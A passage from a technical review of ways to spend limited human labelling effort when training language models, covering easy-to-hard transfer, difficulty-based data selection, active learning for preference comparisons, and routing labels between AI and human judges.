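Using the evaluator as a reward for RL gave weaker results on hard problems. In one experiment, RL raised accuracy on easy problems from 28.2% to 45.4%, but on hard ones only from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven more correct answers among the hard problems in a 500-problem test. In another, iterative DPO on easy problems raised accuracy on hard ones from 14.9% to 16.0%, but adding hard problems for which only the evaluator provided feedback lowered it to 10.7%. An evaluator can therefore be good enough to choose among finished answers but not reliable enough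 to train on.

These results give a developer with a limited budget a reason to have people check the steps of solutions to problems they understand well. A reward model trained on those checks can then help select answers to problems that would take people too long to judge.

### Where transfer breaks down

Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They sorted each dataset by difficulty for models and divided it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned a model on each bin separately and tested it on the other nine. They used seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

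Training on one bin helped most with the neighboring bins and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes accuracy fell below the zero-shot score. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model worse at the easy ones. So a developer who trains only on hard cases can't assume that the model will also do well on easy ones.

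The pattern was clearer for some datasets and models than for others. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any bin made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer across difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly showed none. Some bins were also very small. The dataset of questions about long stories had 756 items, so each bin contained about 76.

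Some drops below zero-shot scores may have had other causes. Every model got worse when the researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions supplied with MATH, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. Fine-tuning can evidently hurt a model when the example answers differ too much from its own way of writing. This mismatch could lower scores at every difficulty level, but it doesn't readily explain why nearby bins benefited more than distant ones.

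### Why RL can favor the hardest examples

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) made a very different recommendation in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They assumed a developer could afford only a tenth of the available training questions, and compared the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth of medium difficulty and a random tenth.

They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm in which the model makes several attempts at each question. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

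With a pass rate of $p$ and $G$ independent attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight attempts, this gives:

| Pass rate | Chance that the group is useful |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

At the start of training, a question with a 10% pass rate is as likely to be useful as one with a 90% pass rate. But as the model improves, the harder question's pass rate rises toward 50% and the easier one's toward 100%, so the harder question stays useful for longer. In the experiments, the hardest GSM8K questions gave Qwen3-4B a mixed group (some answers right, some wrong) on 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest.

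The table shows the improvement in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Labeling the hardest questions always worked best, but labeling random ones came within five points. For Llama, which started out much weaker, the choice hardly mattered. The main lesson is to avoid using all the labels on questions the model can already answer.

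A gain of 39 points also means Qwen3-14B started at 61% or lower on grade-school math. That is low for such a capable model, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format.

Other results in the paper are less certain. A second task, which involves keeping track of shuffled objects, had only 125 training puzzles, so each tenth contained about 12. Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 competition problems, with eight attempts at each, to see whether the benefit carried over to harder problems. The model solved five before training and six after training on the hardest GSM8K questions, which is too small a difference to show that it did.

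The researchers also used known answers to measure each question's pass rate. A developer deciding which questions to label doesn't have those answers. The developer can roughly estimate the pass rate from how often the model's attempts agree, but a hard question will look easy if the model keeps making the same mistake.

### Preference pairs that do harm

The hardest comparisons between responses can make training worse. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied DPO on existing preference datasets. They trained models on half of each dataset and counted a pair in the other half as difficult if those models predicted its recorded preference badly.

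Leaving out the hardest half of a large preference dataset, and training on the rest from easy to hard, improved two models. When an AI judge compared their responses with GPT-4-Turbo's, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The method tends to favor longer responses, but both models' length-adjusted win rates also rose.

To test whether wrong labels explained the harm from difficult pairs, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. The harm remained, so they concluded that mislabeling was not the main cause. However, if half of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would still leave half wrong. The test rules out that most of the labels were backwards, but not that many were close to random. If two responses are almost equally good, the recorded preference may not reliably predict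 which one a second judge would choose.

Their explanation is that the difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn. To support this, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger models seem to make better use of difficult pairs, though even the largest did best without some of them.

This filtering doesn't directly save human labor, because it can identify the difficult pairs only after people have labeled every pair. But a developer could filter an early batch and inspect the rejected pairs before ordering more labels. The developer can ask for clearer comparisons if most of the rejected pairs are near-ties, but may need better judges if they depend on specialist knowledge.

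### Why the experiments disagree

Each experiment used its own definition of "hard" and its own training method:

| Study | What made a case hard | How the model learned | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human measures, such as school grade | Examples in the prompt, probes, SFT | Easy examples gave most of the benefit of hard ones |
| Sun and colleagues | Level of competition problem | Reward models, SFT, RL | Evaluators trained on easy problems helped with hard ones |
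| Kordi and colleagues | Failure by many models | SFT | Benefits faded as difficulty levels moved apart |
| Pikus and colleagues | Low pass rate for the model in training | RL | The hardest questions helped most |
| Gao and colleagues | Preferences that trained models failed to predict | DPO | Removing the hardest pairs helped |

The definition of difficulty explains part of the conflict. Questions that are easy for people vary widely in how hard they are for models, so an "easy" training set chosen by school grade may already contain many questions that models find hard. Kordi and colleagues' easiest bin contains no such questions. But the definition can't explain the whole conflict, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure and still found strong transfer. However, they divided the data less finely, so their easy and hard groups were closer in difficulty than the opposite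 ends of a ten-bin scale.

The model's starting point matters too. Llama-2 70B, with only pre-training, solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems zero-shot and 56.2% with eight worked examples of mixed difficulty. Eight examples can't have taught it much arithmetic, so they probably showed it how to lay out its reasoning and give an answer. Easy examples can do that as well as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions, so easy examples had less to add and fine-tuning could do more harm.

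The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes models trained on small planning problems and tested on larger ones. Every method except ordinary SFT improved accuracy on the larger problems, and GRPO helped most. This fits the weak transfer that Kordi and colleagues found with SFT. Pikus and colleagues' preference for the hardest questions also depends partly on how GRPO learns, since SFT, unlike GRPO, can learn from an example answer to a question the model always fails.

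None of the five studies in the table varied the definition of difficulty, the starting model and the training method together, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. A developer should give most weight to results from the training method they plan to use.

### How reliable is a difficulty label?

Pass rates are also imprecise, because developers usually estimate them from a handful of attempts. A model that solves a question 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, which makes the question look impossible. Pikus and colleagues used five attempts per question on GSM8K, so their hardest tenth probably included some moderately difficult questions that the model scored low on by chance.

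Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured the size of this problem for a small Qwen model on 1,023 MATH problems. They called a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. Then they evaluated the same model twice and compared the two lists of hard problems, dividing the number of problems on both lists by the number on either. Some of the agreement figures come from a statistical model that they checked against further evaluations:

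| Attempts per problem | Agreement between the two lists |
|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | about 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |

If each list contains 100 problems, an agreement of 0.63 means the lists share only about 77. The model is the same in both evaluations. Most of the disagreement comes from problems near the 10% cut-off, where one extra success can change the label.

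How a developer combines evaluations also matters. When the researchers pooled 128 attempts into a single pass rate, agreement was 0.88. When they divided the same attempts into four groups of 32 and counted a problem as hard only if it was hard in all four groups, agreement fell to 0.79. Pooling is therefore better when all the attempts come from the same model.

A problem that the model rarely solves can also easily look impossible. An earlier method would have excluded 218 problems because at least one training run had recorded no success on them. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

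Noisy labels may harm training less than they harm claims about individual problems. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of a difficulty filter, one of which removed more than five times as much useful training signal as the other. The resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on new problems. The experiment wasn't sensitive enough to show that the filters were equally good, and it used one small model and one set of math problems. Still, it suggests that a rough division into easy, medium and hard can be good enough for choosing training cases. Permanently discarding a case because the model failed eight times is harder to justify.

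### Label a spread and keep hard cases for testing

Before collecting labels, a developer should record estimates of how much work each case will take a person to judge and how often the model gets it right. Cases that are easy for people but hard for the model, such as the question about the rolling ball, are especially worth labeling, because the labels take little work and are likely to be correct, and the model still has something to learn. Cases that are easy for both need only a few labels, unless tests show that the model is getting worse at them.

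The training set should also include some cases that are hard for people. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) measured how accurately models used required terms in translations. With the same amount of training data, accuracy was 78.7% with only easy examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. Making a quarter of the examples hard produced 71% of that improvement. If hard labels cost several times as much as easy ones, a developer might reasonably use hard examples for only a quarter of the data.

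The right share will differ between tasks, but there is other evidence against choosing only the easiest or only the hardest cases. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a stronger model guides a smaller one on the smaller model's own answers. Training on only very easy or only very hard math problems generally gave worse results than training on a varied mixture. The problems came from different datasets, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

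A developer can test the choice with a small pilot. For example, $2,000 might buy 200 easy labels at $10 each, or 120 easy labels and 40 hard ones at $20 each. The developer can train one model on each set and compare them on the same test, which should include both hard and easy cases. Training on hard cases can make a model worse at easy ones, and a test with only hard cases could miss that.

The hard test cases need correct labels, even if most of the training labels come from easy ones. Suppose two models answer hard yes-or-no questions correctly 90% and 80% of the time. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, the models will appear to score 74% and 68%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 6. The number of test cases also matters. With 200 cases and a true accuracy of 60%, a model's measured score will usually be within about 7 points of the truth, which is close enough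 to detect a serious failure but not a small improvement. Money for expert reviews and repeated judgments is therefore often better spent on these test cases than on training cases, where a few wrong labels do less damage.

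## Can an algorithm choose which comparisons people should judge?

A developer who sorts cases by difficulty usually does it once, before anyone has labeled them. In *active learning*, the learning algorithm repeatedly picks cases for people to judge and learns from their verdicts throughout training. One recent active learning method matched ordinary training with a tenth of the comparisons. However, software made the judgments in place of people in that experiment, and in other experiments some well-known selection rules did no better than picking at random.

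### How active learning works

For comparisons between responses, a typical loop has five steps:

1. Collect a small random batch of verdicts and train a reward model on them.
2. Have the language model write several responses to each new prompt.
3. Score every possible pair of responses by how much a verdict on it would probably teach the reward model.
4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to raters.
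5. Add the verdicts to the training data, update the reward model and return to step 2.

The loop depends on the score in step 3. The simplest choice is uncertainty sampling, which gave Mallen and Belrose only a small gain. For comparisons, it picks the pairs where the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. But the model can predict 50% either because it hasn't yet learned which response people prefer or because it has correctly learned that people are evenly split. In the second case, the model learns almost nothing from another verdict.

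An *ensemble* can tell these situations apart. It is a group of models that learn from the same verdicts but start from different random settings. Where the verdicts so far settle the matter, the members tend to agree, and elsewhere their predictions scatter. Suppose four members predict the chance that a person will prefer response A:

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance between members |
|---|---|---:|---:|
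| Known toss-up | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsettled question | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The variance is the average squared distance from 0.5, so for the unsettled question it is $(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.125$. If $p_k$ is the prediction of member $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average, the total uncertainty about the next verdict splits into two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_k(1-p_k) \;+\; \text{variance of } p_k$$

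Both pairs have a total uncertainty of 0.25. For the toss-up, all of it is randomness that, according to every member's predictions, more labels would not remove. For the unsettled question, half of it is disagreement between members, which more labels can remove. A rule that uses only the average prediction treats the two pairs as equally useful.

The members of an ensemble can share a mistake, which their variance won't reveal. If the first few hundred verdicts favor long answers, every member may learn to score longer answers higher, and the variance will be low on the pairs that would correct this. Sending raters some random pairs as well helps guard against the problem and takes little of their time.

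In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used ensemble variance to choose which comparisons people judged for simulated robot tasks and Atari games. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks.

### Sixteen responses and a hundred opinions

People's judgments of a model's own responses become less useful as training changes what the model writes, which is a reason to collect them during training and to learn as much as possible from each one. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, combined the two ideas.

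Asghari and colleagues started with Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters that had already gone through SFT, and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Their algorithm takes 64 prompts at a time. For each one, the current model writes sixteen responses, which form 120 pairs. The reward model includes an ensemble of 100 small networks that share one large body, so the ensemble adds well under 5% to the reward model's size. Each network predicts the verdict on every pair, and the algorithm sends the judge the pair for which the predictions have the highest variance. After 64 choices, the algorithm updates the reward model and then the language model. They call this *information-directed exploration*.

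In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between those would reveal little more than which wording a person prefers. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which reading of the comment is right.

Each prompt gets exactly one judgment, so the method doesn't cover fewer prompts to collect more judgments on each. It changes only which two responses the judge sees. The researchers leave choosing the prompts for future work.

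To find out where the gain came from, they compared four versions:

| Version | Which model writes the responses | Which pair goes to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model, throughout | Random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 choices | Random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 choices | Highest variance of sixteen |

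Comparing the offline and online versions shows the effect of updating, and comparing the online and information-directed versions shows the effect of selection. (The information-directed version also has a slightly more complex reward model, but a similar change didn't help the others.) Updating and selection both improved the *win rate*, the average probability that the judge prefers the new model's response to the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed version matched the offline version's win rate with 200,000.

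That tenfold saving comes from updating and selection combined. A developer who already updates the model every few dozen choices should expect a smaller saving from adding selection. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active selection, which used a narrower range of prompts, at two to five times.

The online gain also depended on a fix to the training method. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. In this algorithm, the training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats the other response, minus a half. If that probability is 0.6, the better response gets +0.1 and the worse one gets −0.1. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. A nudge of 0.02 changes them to +0.12 and −0.08. The nudge prevented the collapse, and the alternatives they tried (a lower learning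 rate, or going back to an earlier version of the model) gave worse results.

### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* also projects that a million choices would do the work of a billion offline ones. The projection comes from fitting a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ choices:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The win rate is 50% when $n = a$ and approaches 100% as $n$ grows, at a speed set by $b$. Each version has its own $a$ and $b$. Setting the two curves equal, the number of offline choices needed to match the win rate from $n$ directed choices is proportional to $n^{b_{\text{directed}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$.

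The reported figures imply that this power is about 2.2, since going from 20,000 choices to a million is a 50-fold increase, while going from 200,000 to a billion is a 5,000-fold increase. If the power were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so a modest error in the fitted slopes changes the headline figure by a factor of four. The tenfold saving was measured, but the 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation to a billion choices. That is 5,000 times the largest number in the experiment, and nobody knows whether the curves keep their shape that far out.

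Both figures are based on simulated human choices. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback generated every choice. It scored the two responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picked the preferred response at random according to that probability. The same simulator evaluated the finished models on 1,000 prompts they hadn't trained on. The experiment therefore measured how quickly an algorithm can learn this simulator's preferences.

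Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator's preferences are complicated enough for the results to carry over to people, because the simulator is much larger than the models it trained. This answers the worry that the task was too simple, but it doesn't account for the ways people's judgments depart from the Bradley-Terry formula, which the simulator follows exactly and the learning algorithm assumes. The paper also omits details that other researchers would need to reproduce the results.

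### Small gaps or large gaps?

Other researchers have selected pairs by the predicted difference in quality between the two responses, but reached opposite conclusions about what size of difference works best.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing pairs with a small reward gap. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 10,000 comparisons, then had it write eight responses to each new prompt. DPO gives a model an implicit reward for every response, based on how much more likely the response has become since SFT. The researchers used those rewards to find the pair with the smallest or largest gap among the 28 possible pairs, and a reward model called PairRM judged which response was better.

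Training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest margins worked worst. Ranking pairs across the whole dataset instead of within each prompt gave the same order. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to 15,000 others lowered the win rate.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recommend large gaps. They collected responses from 30 models of very different abilities and used an ensemble to predict each response's reward, along with its uncertainty. A large language model acted as the judge, scoring the two selected responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, on four benchmarks after DPO and on a separate test of reward models:

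| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best with likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that seems plausible (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
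| Large Qwen model over small one, no judge (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as possible noise if it is below 0.8 points after DPO or below 2 points for the reward model. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random selection for DPO and no better for the reward model. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. The claim that the method can work with as little as one-sixth of the data is based on this result. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

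DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, always labels a response from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. It uses no verdicts, yet it had the highest average after DPO, which complicates the case for saving human attention by having an algorithm choose comparisons. DPO seems to have benefited mainly from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one, regardless of how they were identified. But DeltaQwen was a poor source of data for reward models, and its results also dropped under two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because its comparisons always use the same two models.

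The two studies can both be right because they measured different gaps. In the 2024 study, the margin came from the model being trained, so a large margin meant that the model already favored one of the responses. A verdict that confirms a large margin changes the model very little. The DPO loss for a pair with margin $\rho$ in favor of the preferred response is $-\log \sigma(\rho)$, where $\sigma(\rho) = 1/(1+e^{-\rho})$, and the strength of the resulting update is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\rho)$, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.05 at a margin of 3.

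Those margins didn't predict quality well either. When Yang and colleagues picked the pair with the largest margin for each prompt, the model's favorite matched PairRM's choice on only 63% of pairs, compared with 55% for the smallest margin. All the responses came from one model, so few of them can have been much better than the rest. In the 2026 study, the responses came from strong and weak models, a separate ensemble predicted the gap in quality, and the model in training had not yet learned from any preferences. A large predicted gap there usually reflected a real difference that the model still had to learn.

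If this explanation is correct, the best pairs have a large difference in quality that the model in training doesn't yet detect. A developer could look for pairs where an independent reward model predicts a clear winner but the model's own margin is near zero or favors the other response. The explanation would also fit the finding by Gao and colleagues that DPO improved without the hardest half of the pairs, since the model can have a small margin on two nearly equal responses and still learn little from comparing them.

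### Tournaments and optimal designs

Selection can be simpler when the goal is to rank a fixed set of items. Chess tournaments often use the Swiss system, in which players with similar scores meet in each round. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this system on 100 artificial items with hidden values. The best version, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items in each round so that $p(1-p)$ is as large as possible, where $p$ is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to recover the hidden values more accurately than Swiss InfoGain did.

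This rule can't distinguish a prediction near 50% that reflects a lack of data from one that reflects a true toss-up. That flaw does less harm in a tournament, where early predictions near 50% mostly reflect a lack of data. But with 2,500 comparisons of 100 items, each item appears about 50 times, which is a lot. The approach might suit a developer ranking 100 finished pieces of work on the same task. Most preference training has thousands of prompts, and responses to different prompts can't sensibly be compared with each other.

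Statisticians have a more general theory, called *optimal experimental design*, for deciding in advance which measurements will make an estimate most precise. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe how it applies to comparisons. A vector $z$ records how the two responses differ on a set of features, and the reward difference is $z^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the unknown weights of the features. If a share $\lambda_z$ of the labels goes to each pair, the information they provide is

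$$H = \sum_z \lambda_z \, p_z(1-p_z)\, z z^\top$$

where $p_z$ is the chance that a person prefers the first response. The uncertainty about a pair's reward difference after $N$ labels is then proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z / N}$. A *D-optimal* design chooses the shares that make the range of plausible weights as small as possible in volume, and a *G-optimal* design makes the largest uncertainty about any pair as small as possible.

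Zhao and Jun object that neither design accounts for whether the order of a pair is already clear. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.3, give or take 0.8, for another. The first range runs from 1 to 5, so the first response is almost certainly better. The second runs from −0.5 to 1.1, so either response could be better. A G-optimal design would still concentrate on the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimate from the uncertainty and sends the pair with the highest result to a rater. Here it would choose the second pair, which scores $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, over the first, which scores $2 - 3 = -1$.

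They also offer a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee. The final reward model will order every pair in the set correctly with a probability that the developer chooses in advance, such as 95%. The number of labels needed depends on how close the pairs are. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that verdicts follow the assumed formula exactly, and that there are no perfect ties. It also requires a final round that collects fresh labels for every query made in the main rounds, because the proof doesn't hold for labels gathered adaptively.

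In one of the paper's examples, 100 comparisons each test a separate feature, and the reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width alone needs about $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels, while the greedy rule needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$. Half of those 200 labels go to one near-tie, on which people choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. Getting that pair wrong would hardly affect the quality of the model's responses, so a developer may not want to collect those labels for a guarantee that covers it. Zhao and Jun call it an open question how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model that trains on it.

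An algorithm can also influence comparisons earlier, by changing which responses the language model writes. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to the training objective that encourages the model to write unfamiliar kinds of response. The bonus is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of past comparisons in the same direction of feature space, so after 100 comparisons it is about a tenth of what it was after one. This could help when the best response is a kind that the model would almost never write by chance, since a selection rule can only choose from responses the model has written.

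### Which answers are worth checking

In RL with checkable answers, the label is the correct answer to a question. If nobody has written one, the model can make many attempts and treat its most common answer as correct. This works for a while, but training on wrong majority answers makes the model repeat them more often, and accuracy eventually collapses. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which questions to label when the budget covers only 20% of them.

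One way to measure the value of a label is by how much it would change the training signal. In GRPO, that signal is each attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, five give the same answer, and that answer is treated as correct. If it is correct, the true label changes nothing. If all eight attempts are wrong, the correct signal is zero for every attempt, and the distance between the original and correct signals is 2.8. If the five are wrong and the other three are right, every reward is reversed, and the distance is 5.7. The most valuable questions to label are therefore those where a large minority of attempts have found the correct answer.

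A developer can't calculate this distance without knowing the answer. The researchers' method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it from signs such as the lengths of the attempts and how the answers are distributed. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE trains on the answers most likely to be. The other estimates the distance for the remaining questions. CARE buys labels where the predicted distance is largest and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems for three sizes of Qwen model:

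| Questions that got a true answer | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by spread of answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by response probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20%, with the largest true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

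Selecting questions by either of the two standard measures of uncertainty worked about as well as selecting them at random. More surprisingly, labeling randomly chosen questions was no better than labeling none. CARE closed most of the gap to full labeling, but part of its advantage came from discarding doubtful questions, while the other methods kept training on every wrong majority answer they hadn't corrected. This is why CARE could beat even a rule that used the true distances.

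CARE had beaten all the other methods, but when Wang and colleagues removed the unlabeled questions from those methods' training, they improved and CARE beat only most of them. Accuracy fell when CARE's choice of labels was replaced with a random choice among the doubtful questions, so the selection did help. A developer can get some of the benefit just by leaving out machine-made labels that are probably wrong.

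### How to spread labels over training

Active learning raises a question of timing, because labels bought early affect which responses the model writes later. Yang and colleagues divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds of DPO in different ways and compared the resulting models with GPT-4:

| Prompts in each round | Win rate, judged by PairRM | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
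| 10,000 each time | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Saving most of the budget for the end did worst with both judges. The researchers suggest that spending more early produces a better model after the first round, which then writes more useful responses for later rounds. They prefer early spending to even spending, but the two judges disagree about which is better, and the difference under GPT-4 is about three of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so the results support even spending equally well.

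More frequent rounds keep the verdicts relevant to the current model, but each round has to wait for people. If raters take one working day to return a batch of any size, 20,000 comparisons take:

| Comparisons per round | Rounds | Working days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 313 | 313 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 4 |

The simulator in the Google DeepMind study returned judgments without this delay. A developer could keep 64 raters on call and get a batch back in minutes, but would pay for their waiting time between batches. With larger batches, the saving would probably fall between the periodic and information-directed results.

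### What if the chosen questions are harder?

Measuring human effort by the number of comparisons assumes that every comparison takes equally long and gets an equally reliable answer. Yang and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. The assumption is unlikely to hold for people, who take much longer over some pairs than others. Selecting the pairs a reward model is most uncertain about may well give people more of the slow ones, since those pairs may contain unusual subject matter or two long arguments that reach different conclusions, which are also hard for people to judge.

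The formula $N(2p-1)^2$ gives a sense of how large this effect could be. Suppose raters judge a random pair in one minute with 80% accuracy, and a selected pair in two minutes with 65% accuracy. The lower accuracy makes each verdict count for a quarter as much, and each takes twice as long, so selected pairs must otherwise be eight times as informative to be as useful per minute of rater time. A selection rule that appeared to need a tenth as many comparisons as random selection would save 20% of the raters' time, and one that appeared to need a fifth as many would increase it by 60%. Simulators that follow the Bradley-Terry formula already give less reliable verdicts on close pairs, so their results include some of the lost accuracy but none of the extra time.

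By contrast, rules that prefer large gaps select pairs that people can judge quickly and accurately, but those judgments are less needed if an algorithm can predict them. DeltaQwen's success without any judge suggests this.

The evidence so far can't show how large these effects are in practice, because software or existing data supplied the answers:

| Study | Selection rule it favors | Source of the answers |
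|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Highest variance in an ensemble | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Yang and colleagues | Smallest predicted margin | PairRM, a reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Largest predicted gap | Large language model |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Closest match in a tournament | Formula with random noise |
| Zhao and Jun | Uncertainty minus estimated difference | Existing preference datasets and synthetic data |
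| Wang and colleagues | Largest predicted change to the training signal | Answers supplied with a math dataset |

The 2017 robot and Atari work asked people to judge comparisons selected by an algorithm, but it used automatically generated labels to test whether this selection was better than choosing comparisons at random.

A simple improvement would be to divide each pair's expected benefit by the minutes it is likely to take to judge. If ensemble variance is the measure of benefit, a pair with a variance of 0.12 that needs four minutes scores 0.03 per minute. A pair with a variance of 0.05 that needs one minute scores 0.05, so it should go first. The developer can estimate the minutes from how long people took on earlier pairs of similar length and subject.

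The calculation should also include the cost of preparing each comparison. Generating sixteen chat responses and showing a person two of them costs little. But if each response is an agent run that costs $2 and a judgment costs $5, choosing two runs from sixteen costs $37 per comparison, while generating only two costs $9. Selection would then have to make each comparison more than four times as useful to be worthwhile, unless RL would have produced the extra runs anyway.

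A developer can test a selection rule before relying on it by giving two groups of raters the same number of paid hours, with random pairs for one group and selected pairs for the other. The developer should then train one model on each group's judgments and compare the models on randomly chosen prompts, because selected pairs would overrepresent cases where the reward model was uncertain. The raters' times and their agreement on a few repeated pairs would show whether the selected pairs were harder to judge.

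## Which judgments can be left to AI, and which need a person?

The selection rules in active learning usually assume that one kind of judge labels every chosen case. A developer who also has an AI judge can let it label everything, then pay people to relabel some cases. Choosing which cases go to people is called *routing*. It is difficult because human labels are most useful on the cases the AI judge got wrong, and the developer doesn't know which those are until someone checks.

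### Where a human label adds the most

Suppose a person would label a case correctly with probability $h$, the AI judge with probability $a$, and a human label costs $c$ dollars. Replacing the AI label with a human one then gives

$$\text{gain per dollar} = \frac{h - a}{c}$$

Here are four invented kinds of case, with the gain in percentage points:

| Kind of case | AI judge's confidence | AI judge is right | Person is right | Cost of a human label | Gain per dollar |
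|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two polite replies, almost equally good | 55% | 55% | 60% | $1 | 5 |
| Ordinary factual question | 70% | 70% | 90% | $1 | 20 |
| Legal answer that cites an invented court case | 97% | 40% | 95% | $2 | 27.5 |
| Simple arithmetic | 99% | 99% | 97% | $1 | −2 |

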